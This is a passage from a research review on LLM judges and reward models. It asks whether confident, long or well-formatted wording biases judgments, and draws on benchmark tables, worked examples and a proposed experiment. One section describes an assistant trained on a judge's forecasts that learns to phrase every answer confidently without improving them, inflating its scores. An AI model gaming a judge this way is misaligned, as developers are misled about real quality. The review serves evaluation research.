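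Simulating an outcome also doesn't help a judge catch errors that the outcome doesn't reveal. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant with hindsight training said that the only suitable model cost $950, although another cost $770. The customer bought the more expensive one, found that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. The same could happen with the loan. A simulated year in which the user keeps the loan, earns interest on the savings and never misses a payment looks fine until someone works out how much repaying the loan would have saved.

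### What the theorem covers

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how closely hindsight ratings approach ideal ones. It concerns a rater who compares two sequences of events and observes $N$ steps of what follows each. The rater is more likely to prefer the better sequence the larger the difference in value. The probability of preferring the first sequence then lies in the range

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

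where $\Delta R$ is the difference in value, $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference into a probability (the same one as in the Bradley–Terry model), and $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater picks the better sequence. The term after the $\pm$ is the most that events beyond the last observed step could add or take away. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this term is 9 for a rater who observes nothing after the conversation. It falls to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A long enough simulation therefore brings the rating as close as one likes to that of a rater who could observe everything.

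This holds only if the observed steps are correct. The formula has no term for mistakes in the simulation itself. Suppose the simulator overstates the value of what follows advice $a$ by an amount $e(a)$. A rater who compares $a$ with another version $a'$ then responds to

$$\Delta R + e(a) - e(a')$$

When the user makes the same decision after both versions in a matched pair, the independence condition makes the two errors equal, so they cancel. Without the condition, the errors may differ, and a longer simulation does not reduce the difference. The loan ends after a year, so a twelve-month simulation covers everything of interest. If the word "Undoubtedly" adds 180 dollars to the predicted result, simulating ten years instead of one will not remove the 180 dollars.

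Liang and colleagues state in their abstract that hindsight protects the training signal even when the assistant's own model simulates the outcomes. This claim rests on the independence condition and the +0.12 result for Llama-2-7B. The theorem addresses a different source of error.

### Event search that starts from the advice

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, use predicted consequences in a way that doesn't satisfy the condition. They focus on advice that looks harmless but does damage later or to people outside the conversation. Given the user's prompt and the assistant's answer, a language model lists events that could follow, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and timescale (days, months or years). The search stops at a fixed depth or once all the new events are unlikely.

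The method then selects the most likely and most severe events and identifies groups they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. The model describes how each group would fare, and the assistant uses these descriptions to rewrite its answer. Sun and colleagues also trained assistants on the rewritten answers with DPO, so that the assistants could later answer without the simulation.

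With $a$ for the prompt and answer together, Sun and colleagues write the chain of predictions as

$$T(s_1 \mid a),\quad T(s_2 \mid s_1, a),\quad T(s_3 \mid s_2, s_1, a),\ \dots$$

The advice appears at every step of the chain. The chain also has no separate step for the user's decision, so the model can't distinguish what the advice persuades the user to do from what happens afterwards.

The method nevertheless did well against other ways of improving an answer. The table compares an assistant that uses event search with one that uses multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. GPT-4o-mini predicted the events in both columns. The three benchmarks contain various kinds of harmful requests.

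| Benchmark | Vicuna-13B as assistant (win / tie / lose, %) | GPT-4o-mini as assistant (win / tie / lose, %) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92 / 6 / 2 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| SafeRLHF | 76 / 10 / 14 | 61 / 21 / 18 |
| WildGuardMix | 54 / 21 / 25 | 50 / 11 / 39 |

The Vicuna assistant also beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 95, 83 and 61 per cent of cases on the same three benchmarks. This is some evidence that working out consequences makes a model attend to substance in a way that general reasoning doesn't.

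Another language model, GPT-4o, chose the winning answers. It compared the two finished answers on 100 prompts from each benchmark, with the order alternated, and didn't observe any consequences. Answers that the assistant has rewritten to explain the risks may well be longer and sound more responsible. A judge with the weaknesses that Xu and colleagues and Tapwal and colleagues found could prefer them partly for that reason. These win rates are weak evidence about surface cues because those cues may have affected them.

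Sun and colleagues have a second result that doesn't rely on GPT-4o's preferences. They assembled 100 prompts about work, education, relationships and similar subjects, in which nothing is openly harmful but acting on the answer could do harm. Event search improved the detection of such harm by more than 20 per cent. This is closer to evidence that predicting outcomes weakens the cues, since the model has to detect harm in prompts that look harmless. However, the people who labelled the prompts worked from lists of possible consequences drafted by a language model, which favours a method that also lists consequences. And because the collection focuses on potentially harmful prompts, a method that predicted harm too readily would score well on it.

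Predicting the right consequences doesn't guarantee a better answer. One test prompt asked how long a cousin should wait in the car during a convenience store robbery. The simulation correctly identified who would suffer, but the rewritten answer urged the user to reconsider and then recommended keeping the cousin's wait as short as possible.

Sun and colleagues classed 71.6 per cent of the mistakes they examined in the predicted chains of events as failures of causal consistency, meaning that an event didn't plausibly follow from the ones before it. They don't report whether these failures were more common with some wordings of the advice than with others.

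Sun and colleagues report that their method gained least on WildGuardMix, which hides many harmful requests inside long fictional stories. They attribute this to the stories, which make it harder for the model to predict the consequences. If they are right, the way someone phrases a request can change the predicted consequences of answering it. A long story disguises harm much more than a confident tone does, and it is in the user's text rather than the advice, but the simulator reads both as part of its input.

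## The case that part of the effect is justified, and how to tell it from bias

A judge may be right to predict a better year for someone told "Repay it now, you will certainly come out ahead" than for someone given a hedged version of the same advice, because wording changes what people do and therefore what happens to them. Confident or well-sourced advice may also be correct more often. If so, a judge that can't check the advice should take its wording into account.

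These two arguments justify different parts of the forecast. Persuasion should affect $P(d \mid a)$, the chance that the user follows the advice. Evidence about correctness should affect the estimate of what happens once the user has followed it. Using that evidence breaks the independence condition of Liang and colleagues, which requires that the predicted state of the world not depend on the text of the advice. The condition therefore excludes useful evidence along with bias. This doesn't reduce accuracy when the simulator has both interest rates, but it may reduce it a good deal when the simulator has neither.

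### How far wording changes what people do

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured something close to a follow rate. Forty-five bilingual speakers per language saw hard geography questions with the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the model 66 per cent of the time in English, 55 per cent in French, 62 per cent in German and 79 per cent in Japanese. People generally rely less on hedged answers, but the Japanese speakers ignored hedges more often in Japanese than in English. A fair forecast for a Japanese user should therefore depend less on whether the advice is hedged.

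People rely even more on plain answers ("The answer is...") than on emphatic ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, also found that users rely heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers express certainty. If this holds for financial advice, "Undoubtedly, you should repay the loan" will persuade no more users than "Repay the loan", and perhaps fewer. The persuasion argument then justifies predicting that fewer users will follow hedged advice, but not that more will follow plain advice if "Undoubtedly" is added.

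In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models present their answers in nine styles, each combining "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants then estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Their estimates rose with each step up in certainty. Estimates were also higher for short explanations than for none, and higher still for long ones, but the longer explanations didn't make participants any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

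Most of these explanations differ in more than certainty, because the unsure versions often gave reasons for doubt that the sure versions left out. In a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the unsure explanation mentioned that they might move in different directions. Only the versions with no explanation, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", differ in certainty alone. The study also measured belief, which people may not act on. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in the average length of the chatbot's messages between people who later followed its advice and people who didn't. Length wasn't randomised, so this is weak evidence, but a judge shouldn't predict that people will follow advice more just because it is longer.

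Citations may affect reliance on right and wrong advice differently. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. If the same holds for loans, attaching a source to the wrong advice to keep the loan could improve the average user's year, because fewer users would follow it. A judge that predicts this improvement would be right, as long as it doesn't also predict that the source makes keeping the loan cost less.

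The content of advice matters to users too. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI system justified it badly. A confident tone may therefore raise the follow rate less for poor advice than for good advice.

The largest study of real decisions is *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. It gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 88 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics and 91 per cent of those of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the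 share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent.

So treatment moved in the direction of the advice, even though a doctor had to agree to each change. The effects were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input. However, the experiment randomised access to the chatbot, not its wording, and a warning about side effects conveys information as well as tone. A chatbot that recommended tests hesitantly might have led to just as many tests.

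Only 17 per cent of patients with access to the chatbot used it. Chen, Li and colleagues estimate that it reduced prescriptions among those users by 27 points, almost six times the effect of offering access. A prompt for "the effect of the advice" therefore has two correct answers, one for all patients offered access and one for those who used the chatbot.

### What following the advice is worth

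A change in the follow rate affects outcomes only if following the advice makes a difference. Let $V$ be how much better off users are when they follow it than when they don't. If the confident version has follow rate $f_c$ and the hedged version $f_h$, tone changes the average outcome by

$$(f_c - f_h)\,V$$

For everyday personal advice, $V$ may be close to zero. Luettgau and colleagues assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Even for high-stakes advice, more than 60 per cent said they had followed it. Yet the two groups didn't differ measurably in well-being by then.

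People who reported following advice improved more than people who didn't. But this was equally true in the control group, where the advice concerned hobbies, so it may reflect the kind of person who follows advice. Luettgau and colleagues couldn't randomise whether people followed the advice and relied on participants' own reports. Good and bad advice may also cancel out in the average. Still, a judge that predicts noticeably happier users a few weeks after confident advice of this everyday kind is probably showing carry-over, since even a large difference in how often people follow such advice would change their happiness little.

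Financial advice has a larger $V$, at least in theory. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following such advice would bring people closer to the saving and investing patterns that standard economic models recommend. This finding concerns the value of the advice if people follow it, not how many do. Blumberg (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that prompts written by women or by people with lower financial literacy received recommendations that led to less wealth. The same confident tone would therefore be worth less to those users.

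In the hospital, even the sign of $V$ is uncertain. Chen, Li and colleagues found no evidence of worse short-term outcomes, but they decline to say whether patients were better off overall. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others needed. We can use these data to check a judge's prediction of fewer prescriptions after a warning, but not a prediction of better health.

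### The arithmetic of justified confidence

Simpler numbers make it easier to separate persuasion from bias. Suppose that following correct advice is worth +1, following wrong advice is worth −1, and ignoring advice is worth 0. Users follow confident advice 90 per cent of the time and hedged advice 60 per cent of the time, whether or not it is correct. Suppose also that a judge knows this but adds 0.2 to its forecast whenever the advice sounds confident.

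| Advice | Follow rate | True average outcome | Judge's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 0.9 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Right, hedged | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Confidence actually improves the outcome of right advice by 0.3 and worsens the outcome of wrong advice by 0.3. The judge predicts that confidence improves the outcome of right advice by 0.5 and worsens the outcome of wrong advice by 0.1. The average of the two predicted effects is +0.2, which equals the bias.

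Both halves of the table are needed to see this. A researcher who tested only correct advice would find an effect of 0.5 but couldn't tell how much of it was persuasion. If they tested only wrong advice, they would find that the judge penalises misplaced confidence and might conclude that the judge is working well, although the penalty should be three times as large.

(The forecast of +1.1 is also impossible, since nobody can gain more than 1. If the scale stopped at 1, the effect on right advice would shrink to 0.4 and the average to 0.15. An experiment needs a scale with room at both ends, or it will understate the bias.)

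The true effects average zero here only because gains and losses are equally large. Suppose that following wrong advice lowers the outcome by 2 instead of 1. Confidence then raises the outcome of right advice by 0.3 and lowers the outcome of wrong advice by 0.6, so its true average effect is −0.15. A judge with an average effect of zero would look fair but would be too favourable to confidence by 0.15.

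Users who can sometimes recognise bad advice move the benchmark the other way. If confidence raises the follow rate of wrong advice only from 0.6 to 0.7, and losses are again equal to gains, the true effects are +0.3 and −0.1. Their average is +0.1 without any bias at all. For equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the general benchmark is

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_R\, G - \Delta_W\, L\right)$$

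where $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_W$ are the amounts by which confidence raises the follow rates of right and wrong advice, $G$ is the gain from following right advice and $L$ the loss from following wrong advice. The judge's average effect minus $B$ is its average bias towards confidence.

This calculation misses one kind of carry-over. Suppose a judge predicts that all users follow confident advice and only half follow hedged advice. If following the advice produces a gain or loss of 1, the judge's forecasts show effects of +0.5 and −0.5. These average zero, as they should, but each is 0.2 too large in magnitude. Detecting the error requires comparing each effect with its own true value or asking the judge directly how many users will follow the advice.

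### When confidence is evidence

So far the judge has known which advice is right. Suppose now that it can't tell, but does know that 80 per cent of this assistant's confident answers are right and 60 per cent of its hedged ones. With gains and losses of 1 again, the fair forecasts are

$$0.9 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.54 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.12$$

The judge should therefore favour confident advice by 0.42, mostly because confident answers are more often correct, not because they are more persuasive. If both kinds of answer were right 70 per cent of the time, the fair forecasts would be 0.36 and 0.24, a difference of only 0.12. The difference in accuracy accounts for the other 0.30.

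A judge is justified in predicting better outcomes for confident advice only while confidence correlates with being right, and training the assistant on the judge's forecasts can destroy that correlation. Suppose the assistant at first gives half its answers confidently and hedges the other half. Training rewards confidence, so the assistant learns to give every answer confidently without changing what it recommends. Confident answers are now right only 70 per cent of the time, because they include the ones it used to hedge. A judge that still relies on the old correlation forecasts 0.54 for every answer, when the fair forecast is 0.36.

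In this example, users' average outcome rises slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36, because even the formerly hedged answers are right more often than wrong and more people now follow them. But the judge's average forecast rises from 0.33 to 0.54, so most of the improvement the developer sees isn't real. If the loss from wrong advice is 2, users' average outcome falls from 0.12 to 0.09.

Whether real assistants show such a correlation depends on the model. Rathi and colleagues prompted three models to express certainty or doubt in their answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The error rates in English were as follows.

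| Model | Wrong among all answers | Wrong among emphatic answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 38% |

The figures for all answers come from a separate run, so small differences mean little. GPT-4o's certainty carried some information, while the two Llama models' certainty carried almost none. Rathi and colleagues multiply the error rate of emphatic answers by the rate at which people rely on them to get the chance that someone relies on a confident error. That chance is about 7 per cent for GPT-4o in English and 25 per cent for the smaller Llama model. The calculation resembles the wrong-advice half of the worked example, but it leaves out the benefit of following right answers, so making users more hesitant always appears to help.

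If users follow 66 per cent of emphatic answers, gaining 1 when the answer is right and losing 1 when it is wrong, an emphatic answer is worth about 0.51 on average from GPT-4o and 0.16 from the smaller Llama. A judge should therefore give credit for confidence only if the assistant it is scoring is identified. These values are only illustrative, because the follow rate comes from geography questions and the error rates come from exams.

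There are reasons to expect an assistant's confidence to correlate only weakly with its accuracy. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that when models were asked to express confidence, an average of 47 per cent of their confident answers were wrong. They also found that the raters who produced preference data for training were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Training on such data rewards an assistant for hedging less, even where a hedge would be accurate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which the confidence that models stated in their explanations averaged 94 per cent, however good or bad the explanations were, so it would not help a judge tell them apart. These results mostly concern older models, and a newer assistant may express uncertainty more accurately, but a developer would need to measure this before letting the judge rely on the assistant's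 stated confidence.

Language models contain information about whether their answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigned to its own answer and tested how well this separated right answers from wrong ones. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. They came closer to the models' scores when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's probability.

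People's own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate, though. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. An honest hedge is most useful to people who have a better option than following the advice. The borrower has one, and can settle the question by comparing the two interest rates.

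Likewise, once the judge has worked out that repaying the loan saves 600 dollars, the assistant's confidence gives it no further evidence about whether repaying is right. The effect of confidence on the follow rate is still justified. We can therefore distinguish inference from bias by putting the facts in the prompt and checking whether the effect of wording on the predicted result disappears.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

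None of the studies described so far combines all the necessary comparisons. An experiment that did would start with questions that have a known right answer, as the loan question does once the user states both rates. For each question, the researchers would write one right and one wrong recommendation and phrase each twice, once confidently and once with a hedge, giving two matched pairs. They could usefully add a plain version of each recommendation, because people seem to treat plain statements differently from emphatic ones.

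A prompt from *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) can help with the rewriting. It gives a model an answer and a list of hedging words, each with a profile of how confident it sounds, and instructs the model to change the answer's tone but preserve its meaning. Human ratings can then confirm that the tone changed by the intended amount. In examples from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people scored statements from 0 to 100 for confidence. A sentence beginning "I'm positive that" averaged 90, a plain statement 78 and one beginning "If I recall correctly, it might have been" 55. The follow rate still has to be measured separately, because people may rely more on plain statements than on emphatic ones even though they rate the plain ones as less confident.

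The judge then answers four questions about each version, in separate conversations so that it can't adjust one reply to fit another.

| Question to the judge | How a fair judge responds when only the wording changes |
|---|---|
| How good is this advice, from 0 to 100? | Depends on whether the instructions count presentation as quality |
| Of 100 users in this position, how many will follow it? | The number changes as much as real users' behaviour does |
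| A user has followed it. How much better or worse off is the user after a year? | No change if the prompt contains the facts |
| How much better or worse off is the average user who receives it? | Changes only through the follow rate if the prompt contains the facts |

The quality score is included for comparison with the predicted result. The effect of wording on each is measured relative to how widely that measure varies across questions. If wording changes the quality score much more than the predicted result, that would support the view that predicting outcomes weakens the cues' influence.

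Asking about the follow rate and the result separately shows where an excessive effect comes from. If the judge puts the follow rates at $\hat f_c$ and $\hat f_h$ and the results of following at $\hat v_c$ and $\hat v_h$, the difference between its two forecasts should be

$$\hat f_c \hat v_c - \hat f_h \hat v_h = (\hat f_c - \hat f_h)\,\bar v + \bar f\,(\hat v_c - \hat v_h)$$

where $\bar v$ and $\bar f$ are the averages of the two versions. (This again counts ignoring the advice as 0.) Take a judge that gives the correct follow rates of 0.9 and 0.6 but predicts a gain of 1.2 from following confident right advice and 1 from following the hedged version. The formula gives $0.33 + 0.15 = 0.48$. The last term, 0.15, should be zero when the judge has the facts. If the judge's direct answer about the average user differs by more than 0.48, the wording must be affecting that answer in some further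 way.

Half of the prompts would leave out the interest rates. For those prompts, the judge may legitimately predict a better result after confident advice, but only to the extent that this assistant's confident answers are right more often. The researchers could measure that from a sample of its ordinary answers. They could also tell the judge that the tone was chosen at random. A judge that had been treating tone as evidence should then ignore it, whereas a biased judge might still predict better results after confident advice.

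### Where the true values come from

The benchmark requires follow rates measured in real people. Simulated users are a poor substitute. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* that, among other errors, simulated users change their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts. Researchers building the benchmark would randomly assign users to one version of the advice and record what they did, since self-reports like those in Luettgau and colleagues' study can be wrong.

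Deliberately giving people bad advice about their own debts would be unethical. A safer experiment would use small decisions with a cash bonus and explain the deception afterwards. This would be somewhat less realistic, because people may respond to tone differently when 600 dollars of their own money is at stake.

The researchers could calculate some outcomes instead of tracking everyone for a year. Once someone has decided to repay the loan, the interest rates determine the result, so the researchers can calculate the true average outcome from those rates and the measured share of people who follow the advice. For investments, they could use recorded prices in the same way. For advice about a relationship or a job, they would have to observe the outcomes, because a confident recommendation may also change how wholeheartedly someone carries it out.

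Even a good reference applies to a limited range of cases. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful trial supports a claim about only one intervention, outcome and setting. Follow rates measured in English with one assistant shouldn't be used to judge forecasts for Japanese users of a different assistant, given the differences Rathi and colleagues found.

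The judge's side of the experiment is cheap. Suppose the judge forecasts on a scale of 100 points, the researchers want to detect a shift of 3 points, and the difference within a matched pair has a standard deviation of 10. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 10^2}{3^2} \approx 88$$

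These should be 88 different questions, because asking about the same loan 88 times would show only how the judge treats that loan. To test right and wrong advice separately, the researchers need 88 pairs of each. If a judge's replies vary a lot from one call to the next, averaging several replies to each version reduces the standard deviation, so the researchers need fewer questions.

Studies of people need far larger samples than studies of language-model judges. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 participants in each group to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, nominally the same size as 3 points out of 10. They wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting it and corrected for multiple tests. They compared separate groups of people, whereas a judge can read both versions of the same advice.

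With 380 people in each group and follow rates near 75 per cent, the margin of error on the difference in follow rates would be about 6 percentage points either way. When following right advice is worth 100 points, the margin on the forecast is also 6 points, twice the shift that the 88 pairs can detect. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,600 people per group. The result question needs no human reference when the prompt contains the facts and states that the user followed the advice, because the correct effect of wording is then zero.

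## Do confidence, length and formatting override correctness or only break ties?

Researchers have tested the first question in that experiment, how good the advice is, more than the others. Their results show how strongly confidence, length and formatting sway a judge when one answer is known to be better. A cue overrides correctness if it makes a judge reject the better answer when it would otherwise have chosen it, and merely breaks a tie if it decides between two answers that the judge would otherwise rate equally.

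The Bradley–Terry formula covers both cases. Let $g$ be the lead, in points, that the judge gives the right answer for its substance, and let $c$ be the bonus it gives for the cue. If only the wrong answer has the cue, the judge picks it with probability

$$\sigma(c - g)$$

Suppose the wrong answer gets a bonus of half a point for sounding confident. A judge that has worked out the interest might give the right answer a lead of 4 points before the bonus. The bonus then raises the chance that the judge picks the wrong answer from 2 to 3 per cent. With a lead of 1 point, it raises that chance from 27 to 38 per cent. If the judge scores the two answers equally on substance, it picks the wrong one 62 per cent of the time. The bonus is the same in all three cases, so the result of testing a cue depends as much on how clearly the judge distinguishes the better answer as on the size of the bonus.

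### Adding the cue to the worse answer

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to measure how often cues make judges abandon the better answer. For each of 12 biases, they took 500 pairs of answers with a recorded human preference. Seven biases concern how an answer is written: length, authority, formatting (which they call beauty), assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and spurious detail. Two concern the context: a claim that most people prefer one answer, and a "wait, wait, wait" between the answers that makes the second look like a correction of the first. The other three are the order of the answers, statements of gender and statements of race.

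For the seven wording biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the cue to the one the raters had rejected and weakening or removing it in the one they had preferred. In one resulting pair, a user asks for "2 plus 2 but spooky". The better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice, and the worse one says the sum is "undoubtedly" 666.

Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human raters. This left 351 of the 500 pairs for assertiveness, 291 for length and 304 for formatting. The filter is meant to remove pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer is better. In one discarded pair, a user wants to have an argument, and the formatting rewrite turned the worse reply into a useful guide to debating. But the filter also removes any pair in which the cue led Gemini to choose the worse answer. The benchmark may therefore understate bias, especially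 in judges that resemble Gemini. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because strong judges often disagree with human raters even when the answers are unaltered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 20 to 26 per cent of unaltered pairs that hadn't been filtered.

Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97. The table gives the bias sensitivity rate, which is the percentage of initially correct verdicts that became wrong once the cue was added. A verdict counts as correct if it agrees with the human raters, who compared overall quality and not only facts.

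| Judge | Assertiveness | Length | Formatting | Authority | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose models** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 20.9 | 26.9 |
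| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| **Models trained to judge** | | | | | |
| Selene-1-Mini | 43.8 | 23.9 | 47.9 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 26.3 | 59.1 | 35.9 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
| Auto-J-13B | 45.5 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 42.4 | 38.5 |
| Prometheus-7B | 68.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 42.4 |
| **Reward models** | | | | | |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 6.3 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
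| Skywork v0.2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 21.6 | 22.2 | 46.8 | 6.6 | 20.6 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 28.1 | 21.4 | 50.2 | 12.4 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 20.7 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 6.3 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 18.6 | 30.8 | 40.4 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM | 20.6 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 26.6 |

(The overall rate for reward models covers nine biases, because a model that scores one answer at a time can't react to their order or to a remark about both.)

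Assertiveness swayed every general-purpose judge less than length or formatting did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an assertive tone reversed about 18 of 306 correct verdicts, and formatting reversed about 59 of 267. The share reversed by biases outside the table ranged from 1.7 per cent for spurious detail to 19.5 per cent for a claimed majority. The small models trained specifically to judge did much worse. Prometheus-7B reversed more than two thirds of its correct verdicts when the worse answer sounded certain, so confidence clearly overrides quality for that judge.

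The formatting rates may overstate bias. In 2 of the 16 formatting pairs the students checked, the changes were so large that the originally worse answer was no longer worse, and a judge that switches to that answer isn't biased. If one in eight of all the formatting pairs had this problem, more than half of Claude's 22.1 per cent could be legitimate switches, but 16 pairs are far too few to settle this.

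Some of the reversals are also noise. Over all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched 1,087 times in the wrong direction and 118 times in the right one, a fall of 22 points. (These falls are probably underestimates, since the filter selected rewritten pairs that a strong judge gets right.)

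A judge can be accurate and still easy to sway. Two of the reward models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM and the Llama version of Skywork-V2, both agreed with the raters on 83 per cent of unaltered pairs, yet the first was twice as sensitive to cues. The scores suggest this is because the cues' effect was larger relative to the lead it gave the better answer. Before Zhou and colleagues added the cues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM gave the better answer an average lead of 1.44 points, and the cues reduced this by 36 per cent. Skywork-V2 gave it a lead of 9.15 points, which the cues reduced by 7 per cent. The two models use different scales, so only the percentages are comparable.

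### Hedged answers

Studies of hedging differ on whether judges mark down a correct answer for sounding unsure. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions. GPT-4o added expressions of certainty or doubt, chosen from the 20 of each kind that language models use most, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural. A judge saw the question, a reference answer and one of these edited answers, and said whether the edited answer was correct. The table shows how often judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

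| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected an extra 19 per cent of correct answers because they contained a hedge. The figure was only 6.6 per cent when the answers came from the Bing chatbot, so the size of the effect depends on the answers as well as the judge. Four of the five judges also accepted emphatic answers slightly less often than plain ones.

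Lee and colleagues gave the same task to nine people, three for each style. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent for both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0 per cent for hedged ones, a difference of one judgment in 300. With only 100 answers in each style, the test could have missed an effect of a few points, but it would have shown one as large as GPT-4o's. Because these people had the reference answer and were asked only about correctness, the result doesn't conflict with the finding that people rely less on hedged answers when they have to decide for themselves.

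In a second test, judges compared a right answer with a wrong one without a reference answer. GPT-4o chose correctly in 93.3 per cent of pairs when both answers were plainly worded, and in 90.3 per cent when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one emphatic. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0 to 52.2 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

The effect can be larger when neither answer is clearly better. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to the same instructions, where both, one or neither could be correct. The judge preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6 per cent of the time when neither model hedged and 22.8 per cent of the time when GPT-4o's answers were hedged, a fall of 36 points. In the test with exactly one correct answer, hedging that answer lowered the same judge's accuracy by 16.5 points. The two drops probably differ because many of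 GPT-4o's wins were narrow.

Datta and Baitalik (2026) separated ties from real differences more clearly in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*. They wrote a right and a wrong answer to each of 320 short factual questions, and phrased each answer both assertively and with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably". Doing this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) gave 5,120 answers. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, had the reference answer throughout.

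In Datta and Baitalik's pilot of 80 answers, the judge accepted 95 per cent of correct assertive answers but only 60 per cent of correct hedged ones. This seemed to confirm a strong penalty for hedging, but some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. After the researchers repaired the sentences, the judge accepted 99.84 per cent of correct assertive answers and 99.92 per cent of hedged ones. When the judge compared answers in pairs and could also declare a tie, the results were as follows.

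| Pair | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both answers wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

So tone decided almost every comparison between two right answers and almost none between a right answer and a wrong one.

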